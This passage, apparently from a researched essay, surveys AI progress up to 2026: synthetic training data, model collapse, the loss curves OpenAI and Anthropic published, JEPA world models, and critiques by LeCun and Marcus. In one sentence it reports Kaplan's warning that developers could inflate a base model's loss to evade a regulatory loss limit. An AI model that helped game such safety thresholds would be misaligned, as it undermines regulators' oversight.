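| Half original pages, half rewritten as tables | 14.8 |
| Half original pages, half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

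Choosing better pages raised the score by three points, and turning half of the text into maths problems added another three and a half. The rewriting didn't require a large model, as one with a billion parameters produced better maths problems than one with 27 billion. Some of the benefit may be practice for the tests, which include a set of school maths problems. But Niklaus and colleagues describe model-written text as a standard part of training by 2026, so developers evidently find it useful.

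The benefit of rewritten text depends heavily on how much is used. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on mixtures of web pages, rewritten pages and model-generated textbooks. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and the textbooks alone were clearly worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the web text was unfiltered and a developer could have removed much of the junk more cheaply. The team also found that model-written text appeared less useful as models got bigger, and their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

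Neither study settles whether training on rewritten text works better than repeating the originals. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using another 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was a 300-million-parameter model trained with carefully tuned repetition. Adding up to 32 rewritten versions of each page had the same effect as 1.48 times as much real text, after which the benefit levelled off. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next worked better, matching the effect of 1.80 times as much real text, and the benefit had not clearly levelled off.

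Kim and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, so practice for tests can't explain the gain. But the rewriting came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens, and some of its knowledge may have leaked into the results. They argue that this doesn't fully explain the gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more. The decisive test would be to train the rewriting model on the same limited text, but they lacked the resources to do so.

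### Does model-written text ruin the next model?

The best-known objection to training on model-written text is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued it with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

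When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a million, and a model writes a million passages. Even a perfect model has a 37% chance of leaving the fact out, and the next model, trained on those passages, can't learn it. Over many generations, the loss spreads to common material, until the models produce little variety.

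In that experiment each new data set replaced the old one. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. Loss rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

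They also proved this for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the new data are a shrinking share of the whole, and generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first. The total is then $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ times the first generation's error, a multiple that never exceeds 1.65 however many generations follow.

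Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since old copies of the web don't vanish when new pages appear. But it doesn't always prevent decline. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests with pictures of faces, quality still fell slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse even when the original data remain. Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. *Position* (2025) points out that the real share shrinks towards zero under accumulation, and argues that an earlier proof requiring a fixed share showed only that such a share is sufficient, not that it is necessary. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, reports that even a small proportion of model-written text can cause collapse.

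In practice, the evidence for collapse depends on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rewritten web pages, but did see the predicted pattern with mixtures containing made-up textbooks. The difference is probably that rewritten pages are still based on human sources. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained a new model on a mixture of real text and the output of an identical model, and the new model outperformed the one that generated the text. The risk of collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text and check what models write, but it doesn't mean that model-written text is useless.

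### Paying for new material

Paying people to write more is an impractical way to enlarge the general supply. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A thousand specialists working at that speed for a year would add less than a tenth of one percent to Llama 3's training text. Their work is worth buying only if a small amount of it teaches the model something missing from the web, such as how a professional reasons through a case.

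Practice environments make better use of an expert's time. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a list of faults and tests for each repair. People build it once, and a model can then make thousands of attempts and learn from the successes. The Believer in Patel's debate expected progress to compound, as a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would learn to succeed ninety times, then move on to tasks twice as long. Reinforcement learning has since worked much like this in mathematics and programming. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists private expert data among the sources of recent progress, but its contribution is hard to measure because laboratories are secretive.

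### Better text or better models?

In September 2026, two researchers published an attempt to measure how much past progress had come from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published model recipe, which covers the network's design and training settings, and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. (They couldn't compare losses, because the models had learned from different text.)

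At $10^{19}$ operations, training on the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Using the 2025 model recipe instead of the 2019 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of 51% a year from data and 24% a year from models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* independently puts one broad category of model improvements at about 30% a year, once developers had a well-tuned version of the basic design.

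The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But using the newest text and the newest recipe together improved computing efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold. Someone who already had the better text therefore gained much less computing efficiency from the better recipe than the separate figures suggest.

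The result may carry over poorly to the largest models. GPT-4 took an estimated five million times as much computing as these runs. Many improvements to model design were meant to keep huge training runs from failing or to handle long documents, so their benefits would hardly show up in such small tests. Small models also have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so careful selection helps them most. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering could leave it rereading the same pages dozens of times. The result may also depend on the easy benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward text that resembles their questions.

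Another problem with using the result to judge whether data was running out is that the models were never short of text. By the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a run of $10^{19}$ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contained. The 12-fold gain therefore measures only data quality. It shows why developers could make progress without a bigger internet, but nearly all of it came from choosing better pages from the same web, and that kind of improvement can't continue indefinitely. The experiment didn't include rewritten text, paid expert data or practice environments, which are the main ways to add to the supply once the best pages have been used.

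## Why did pretraining speed up again in 2026?

OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years, even though training was becoming more efficient every year. In 2026 they began to improve quickly. Outsiders learned this only when the company published its models' losses in November 2026, and they still disagree about the cause.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but wanted laboratories to start using loss as a shared measure for safety limits.

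The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Only the unusually large GPT-4.5 did noticeably better. Losses started falling with GPT-5.3, though GPT-5.5 only got back to about GPT-4.5's level.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives several of the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

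Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The factor of seven is approximate. According to Techkoll, METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted, and at most six of the 13 models came after the break. The earlier models were also not all pretrained separately. GPT-4o and o1 probably shared a base model, so the record looks flat partly because OpenAI kept building on an old one.

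### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus 0.295 a year later, and the three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released, later reached 0.237. Three unreleased models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

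Faisal explains that only the shapes of the companies' curves can be compared, because each company tests its models on its own data and reports the results in its own units. Anthropic's numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but for this reason they don't show that its models are better at prediction. The choice of unit alone can make a large difference. A loss of 0.90 nats per token is 1.30 bits per token, or 0.32 bits per byte if the average token is four bytes long.

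Percentage changes avoid the problem of units, though not the difference in test data:

| Company | Mid-2024 model | Best model released by November 2026 | Best unreleased model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.904 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 (16% lower) | 0.732 (19% lower) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.279 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 (15% lower) | 0.225 (19% lower) |

Over two and a half years the two companies made about the same proportional progress, but nearly all of OpenAI's came at the end.

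Whether Anthropic also sped up depends on which models we count. Its released models improved by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at most about one and a half times as fast from then until Fable 5.2. The three unreleased models improved much faster, by 0.013 in three months, but they are too few to establish a trend. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling.

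### Could the break be a measurement error?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The small test set is probably not a serious problem by itself. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores in roughly the same direction.

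A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could distort the comparison more. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. Its larger vocabulary can fit the same text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, an equally good model that needs only 950 tokens will have a loss of 0.947. That difference is larger than two years of progress at the old rate, so it could hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

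The same effect can't easily explain the fall in 2026. For the figure to drop from 0.904 to 0.761 with no real improvement, a newer tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19% *more* tokens. That would make the models slower and more expensive to run, so a lab would have little reason to do it.

OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at predicting code, which is harder to rule out. The test set contains only code, so adding more or better code to the training text would lower the loss even if the models became no better at anything else. Newer models might also have a lower loss if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, because it would resemble their own output. Ivanov's study of open-weight models is somewhat reassuring, because it found much the same relationship between loss and ability with code, web pages or a mixture of texts. But OpenAI hasn't published its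 models' losses on ordinary prose, which would be a better check.

Training choices can distort loss too. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan warned a developer could make a base model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the parameter adjustments shrink near the end of training. Kaplan was worried that companies would do this to evade a limit on loss, but they could also do it by accident. Measurement problems may therefore have exaggerated the flat stretch, but they are unlikely to have caused all of the later fall.

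### Two years of research arriving at once

gw, the LessWrong user, thinks the break has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no successful large run had yet used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI could then have made quick further progress by using computing power that it had accumulated but not yet put into a successful run.

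gw guesses that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, shared a base model with GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, the next big base model came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for even the largest training runs, since outsiders estimate that these take three or four months. gw is not certain of this account, but argues that METR should have discussed it because it requires no new force behind AI progress.

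The losses are further evidence of failed attempts. Under the scaling law, GPT-4.5's roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute over GPT-4 should have removed about a third of the reducible loss. GPT-4's loss was close to GPT-4o's 0.904. If the lowest possible loss on this code is 0.5, GPT-4.5 should have reached about 0.77, but it reached only 0.876. That result would fit the law if the lowest possible loss were about 0.82, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached a loss well below that.

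So GPT-4.5 probably fell short of the scaling law on this test, even though its benchmark scores had looked roughly on trend. The change of tokenizer could account for some of the shortfall. A likely reason is that OpenAI had too little code to train it on, as Bloomberg reported in 2024, and the test is all code. It would have been a mistake to conclude from this run that bigger models in general had stopped improving.

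We can also ask how unusual the progress was if we ignore the break and look at the whole period. Effective compute is the amount of computing that an unchanged training method would need to reach a given loss, so it grows with either bigger runs or better methods. With the exponent of 0.178 used earlier for reducible loss, and a lowest possible loss of $E$, effective compute grew between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra by a factor of

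$$\left(\frac{0.904 - E}{0.761 - E}\right)^{1/0.178}$$

Nobody has published $E$ for OpenAI's code. Over two and a half years, the factor is about 12 (2.7 a year) if $E$ is 0.5, and about 36 (4.2 a year) if it is 0.6.

These rates are not extraordinary. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed for a given ability several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, though it warns that some of these estimates could be wrong by almost a factor of ten. Better methods alone could have produced OpenAI's average progress, without larger runs. The flat stretch is therefore the strange part of the record, and gw's explanation accounts for it better than any of the others.

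If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its accumulated research and computing. The unreleased November model shows no sign of a slowdown, since its loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But it is only one model, and comparing unreleased models with released ones makes progress look faster than it is.

### Bigger runs or better methods?

OpenAI hasn't said how much computing its recent base models took, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from larger runs. Anthropic has revealed a little more. Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations each. According to 机器之心, these include models that advanced the state of the art, and many took far less.

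That limit is only a few times what GPT-4 is thought to have used in 2023, so bigger runs can't explain much of Anthropic's progress. Kaplan credits algorithms, which have improved so quickly that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ operations in any single run.

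The word "most" allows exceptions, and the statement doesn't cover the unreleased models. Anthropic also had a political reason to publicise it, because American state laws use $10^{26}$ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, and the company has been campaigning for a lower threshold. More importantly, the figure covers only single training runs. Kaplan still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts of it for experiments, model-written training data and reinforcement learning.

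Magic, a small company, has made a much bolder claim about efficiency. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that its method needs less than a tenth of the computing used by the leading open-weight base models. Magic measured loss in bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers. The test material included its own code, code bought from other start-ups, and recent research papers with few citations.

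On private code, a Magic model trained with $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations scored 0.202 bits per byte. DeepSeek V4 Pro got the same score with about 60 times as much computing (48 times by Magic's fitted curve). Magic estimates that its run cost about $500,000. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, improved the score to 0.194. Magic estimates that matching that score with DeepSeek's method would cost over $100 million.

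Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the network, the training procedure and the data, whose effects multiplied, rather than to a single breakthrough. It tested each change on three models, the largest of which used 100 times as much computing as the smallest, and kept only the changes that looked likely to help at larger sizes. Many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones.

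These are Magic's own results for an unreleased model. They also partly reflect specialisation. Magic wants to build coding agents and automate AI research, so it gave less weight to subjects such as sport and local news. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120-fold on computer science papers but 21-fold on mathematics papers. A general-purpose laboratory could copy many of the engineering improvements but would gain less from choosing data to suit a narrow field.

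Magic also checked whether its better base model learned more from reinforcement learning. After brief training on mathematics, the larger model solved 72% of private competition problems, compared with 31% for the one with a tenth of the pretraining compute. This suggests that progress in pretraining still matters for the finished product, although the larger model probably received more reinforcement learning in absolute terms.

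### Did AI do the research?

Some people think research sped up because AI models now do much of it. METR published an investigation of this at Anthropic in November 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

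OpenAI tracks its researchers' use of coding agents, the experiments they run and the code they change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that speed up research but still perform unevenly. Heavy use of agents is good evidence that researchers find them helpful, but it doesn't show how much the agents reduced pretraining loss.

Research done by AI is unlikely to have caused the original break, given the dates. If a large run takes three or four months, a base model released in February or March 2026 had to start training in late 2025, using ideas developed even earlier. Going by Brockman's description of Spud, most of that work happened when agents could complete only short tasks. AI could have contributed much more to the models released later in the year.

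METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns capability, not loss. Nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning, not coding agents, explains the speed-up in capability, and points out that nobody credited agents for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because they were still too weak. If agents were now speeding up pretraining at both companies, we would also expect a clearer break in Anthropic's loss curve. The break may become clearer as more models come out, but so far the evidence that AI is speeding up pretraining is weaker than the evidence for a backlog at OpenAI.

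### Why capability scores did not jump

Neither Epoch's index nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar measure, shows a change in trend in early 2026, though we might expect test scores to rise faster if OpenAI's base models began improving seven times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

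Three of those researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's summary, a model's score depends partly on how good its base model is and partly on how well it uses additional output tokens, since both indexes let models write long answers. The balance between these two factors has changed over time in OpenAI's models. For example, an index might rise by 15 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 13 of those points might come from better use of tokens and two from better base models, while in 2026 five might come from tokens and ten from base models. The index would rise at the same rate even though progress in pretraining had sped up fivefold.

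This hypothesis requires gains from longer reasoning to slow down just as gains from pretraining speed up. The two changes may be linked, because laboratories move people and chips to whatever promises the best return, and OpenAI may have gone back to pretraining as the easy gains from longer reasoning ran out. Testing old and new models with the same small number of output tokens would help test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores should start rising faster in 2026.

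There may also have been a modest break that nobody can see yet. If lower loss had accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's progress before 2026, a sevenfold speed-up in that part would make total progress 1.6 times as fast. That change would be hard to detect from a few models released within nine months. If lower loss had accounted for half, as in Ivanov's study of open-weight models, total progress would have become four times as fast, and the indexes would almost certainly show it.

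Anthropic's figures confirm that the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in capability. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points, with a loss 0.011 lower.

### Does the recovery vindicate scale?

The recovery is strong evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit in 2024. It makes the continuation claim look considerably stronger, since methods that people had declared exhausted produced OpenAI's largest recorded gains in years. Pretraining still has diminishing returns, but OpenAI's loss fell quickly because its effective compute grew fast enough to outweigh them.

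Efficiency and scale are hard to separate as causes of the speedup, even though Anthropic and Magic say they needed little computing, because many efficiency improvements work better in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls these improvements scale-dependent. Suppose an old method reduces the reducible loss in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, and a new one in proportion to $C^{-0.18}$. If they perform equally well at $C = 1$, the old method needs $C^{0.2}$ times as much computing to match the new method at $C$. That is about four times as much when the new method uses a thousand units of computing, and 16 times as much when it uses a million.

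MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that improvements of this kind account for most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the past decade. Most of the other innovations its researchers tested gave small efficiency gains that did not grow with scale and together came to less than tenfold. A company that had never built large models would have gained much less from the same discoveries. Magic's experience is consistent with this, since the company had to test every change at several sizes to find the ones worth keeping.

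The record of 2026 therefore supports people who expected scaling to keep working when combined with better methods. GPT-4.5 had already shown that a bigger run with the old method was not enough, and little in the 2026 record suggests otherwise.

Future loss curves may be harder to interpret, because laboratories have started to talk about deliberately slowing down. OpenAI published its losses as part of a proposal for common limits, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If companies do slow down, their losses could level off even though the scaling law still holds.

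## Can a model trained mostly on text understand the world and discover anything new?

A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting text. Some prominent critics never doubted that it would, but they argue that even a superb predictor of text would not understand the physical world, or could not come up with anything people had not already written. Before 2026, most of the evidence came from puzzles and small experiments. Then systems built on LLMs proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and began to control robots. These were much harder tests of both objections.

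### A four-year-old's eyes

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing alternatives to LLMs, argues that text contains too little of the world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives LeCun's calculation. An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which take up about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

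$$\text{text: } 25 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.8 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

$$\text{vision: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

By the age of four, a child has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, because text records only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and leaves out most of our intuition about physics, space, and cause and effect.

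The arithmetic is right for training sets, though LeCun also says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 500 trillion. But a count of bytes says little about how much there is to learn from them. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while a page of text can hold the result of years of work. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to understand the world, so all that visual data can't be necessary. (They still touch things and move around, so this doesn't show that text would be enough.)

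LeCun has a better argument about which things can be predicted at all. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, and that most information in the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. (His older argument, that errors in long answers must compound, fits reasoning models poorly.)

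### Predicting states instead of raw data

An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. Video is harder because a model predicting every pixel of a street scene would have to predict how each leaf will move, which nobody can know and hardly matters to a driver.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. During training, the encoder receives two related inputs, such as two parts of the same picture, and learns to make the embedding of one predictable from the embedding of the other. It never has to reconstruct the picture, so it can ignore the leaves. In the simplest version the training program minimises

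$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 + \Omega(f)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs. The first term is small when related inputs have similar embeddings. An encoder could make it zero by giving every input the same embedding, which would be useless, so the second term penalises embeddings that vary too little.

For a robot, developers add a second network, called a predictor, that takes the present state and a possible action and estimates the next state. The result is a world model, which lets the robot compare the likely effects of several actions before it moves. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 that moved particular objects on command, although it had never seen them before.

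So far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The head of Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". These models also need a lot more data, ideally first-person video of everyday chores, which is much scarcer than text. Some start-ups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. World models may therefore face a worse data shortage than the one critics predicted for LLMs.

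The two approaches can also be combined. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on LLM-JEPA, a method that trains a language model on next-token prediction and a JEPA objective at the same time.

### A small model that agrees with a vision model

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun tested the idea on text in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They measured how closely a text model's representations match those of DINOv2, a model trained on images. Using 1,024 images with captions, they found the ten other captions with the most similar embeddings to each caption, did the same for the images, and counted how many of the ten matched. Two unrelated models would share 0.1 neighbours out of ten on average.

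| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, trained on pairs of texts about the same image | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5, an ordinary LLM | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA, trained on pairs of damaged copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |

The first JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement. Balestriero and LeCun attribute this to the pairs each method learns to link. The JEPA learns from pairs such as two people's descriptions of a beach, which have only the beach in common, whereas next-token prediction uses some of the model's capacity on the author, style and subject that a passage shares with its continuation. The two researchers also proved that, under idealised conditions, a text encoder and an image encoder trained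 separately on two views of each scene learn the same embedding, apart from a rotation.

*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) summarised the claim as a small model with good training data representing the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. But training the JEPA requires knowing which texts describe the same scene, and in the large experiments a captioning program generated two of the three texts for each image from the image itself. Visual knowledge could therefore reach the text model through the captions. In a smaller test, replacing those captions with rewordings made from text alone cut the score from 1.07 to 0.60. The 1.84 score is also an average of three training runs, and a fourth run with one setting changed scored 1.21.

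More importantly, agreeing with a vision model doesn't show that a model can perform tasks. The JEPA in this study can't hold a conversation, write a program or plan, and the proofs don't cover the kind of JEPA that predicts the effects of actions. The study is good evidence that the choice of training pairs can matter more than model size for this kind of agreement. But one result is awkward for LeCun. Qwen2.5 learned from text and still agreed with a vision model fifteen times more often than chance, so text evidently contains quite a lot of information about what the world looks like.

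### Othello and New York

If next-token prediction can produce a world model, researchers should be able to find one inside a trained network. In 2022 a team led by Kenneth Li trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to make legal moves. The researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they altered the represented state of a square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation to play.

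A team led by Keyon Vafa later trained similar models on turn-by-turn driving directions for New York. The models gave nearly flawless directions, but when the team reconstructed the street map those directions implied, it was full of streets that don't and couldn't exist. These errors mattered in practice, because many of the models' routes failed when the team forced them to take occasional detours.

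Transformer calls the evidence mixed, which is fair, but the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The Othello model learned from randomly generated games, which reach all sorts of odd positions. Most of the New York models learned from sensible routes, which rarely stray into the situations a detour creates. When Vafa's team trained a model on random wandering through the city, it coped with detours far better. Next-token prediction can therefore build a sound world model if the training data cover enough different situations, but a model can also get ordinary cases right with a badly wrong map. High scores on familiar tasks don't tell us which has happened. (Both experiments used small models with a single subject, so they tell us little about what a leading LLM has learned.)

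### Why Marcus wants rules

Gary Marcus has made a related complaint about neural networks since the 1990s. In one of his early experiments, a small network learned to copy binary numbers but was trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it copied the other digits and still put a 0 at the end. A person would have noticed that the output always equals the input. In an ordinary computer program, a programmer can write that rule with a variable, and it then works for every number.

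Marcus expects LLMs to have the same weakness on a larger scale, performing well on inputs that resemble their training data and unreliably on others. More data would make unfamiliar situations rarer but would not give the model the rule. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, databases and logical procedures.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, applies a similar argument to invention. Cao told Transformer that an LLM is like a dense net, in which more data makes the mesh finer but always leaves holes. On this view, an LLM can recombine what it has stored but can't form truly new concepts. Unreasonable Labs says its system suggested a layered lattice, like a butterfly's wing, for a 3D-printed sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. But Transformer's writer and editor got a similar suggestion from an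 ordinary LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so this example doesn't show that a symbolic system can invent anything an LLM can't.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

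On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On hard puzzles both kinds scored zero, a collapse that made headlines. More surprisingly, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left, and giving them the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Marcus promoted the study as support for his view, pointing out that conventional programs had solved this puzzle for decades.

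The best-known reply was "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. It pointed out that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disc puzzle needs about 330,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, and the models scored zero on those too. Models could write a correct program to print the moves when asked for one.

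Both complaints are valid, but they explain only part of the collapse. The models were already failing the 10-disc puzzle, whose solution fits easily within the limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed river crossings that needed only 11 moves. The scoring matters more, because one wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the 10-disc puzzle 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would solve it about once in 29,000 attempts. A score can therefore fall to nearly zero without any sudden loss of understanding.

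This doesn't explain why the models stopped early or gained so little from being given the procedure. Those findings are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 did not follow rules reliably, as Marcus had argued, but they turned out to be a poor guide to the limits of LLMs. Within months, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go in Sinha and colleagues' addition test.

### The proofs of 2026

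Mathematics is a good test of whether LLMs can discover anything new, because nobody can copy a proof that doesn't exist yet. Williams (2026) describes rapid progress in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a somewhat famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and in October it released hundreds of results at once (706 by Williams's count, 377 by *Quanta Magazine*'s). LLMs also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves concentrate.

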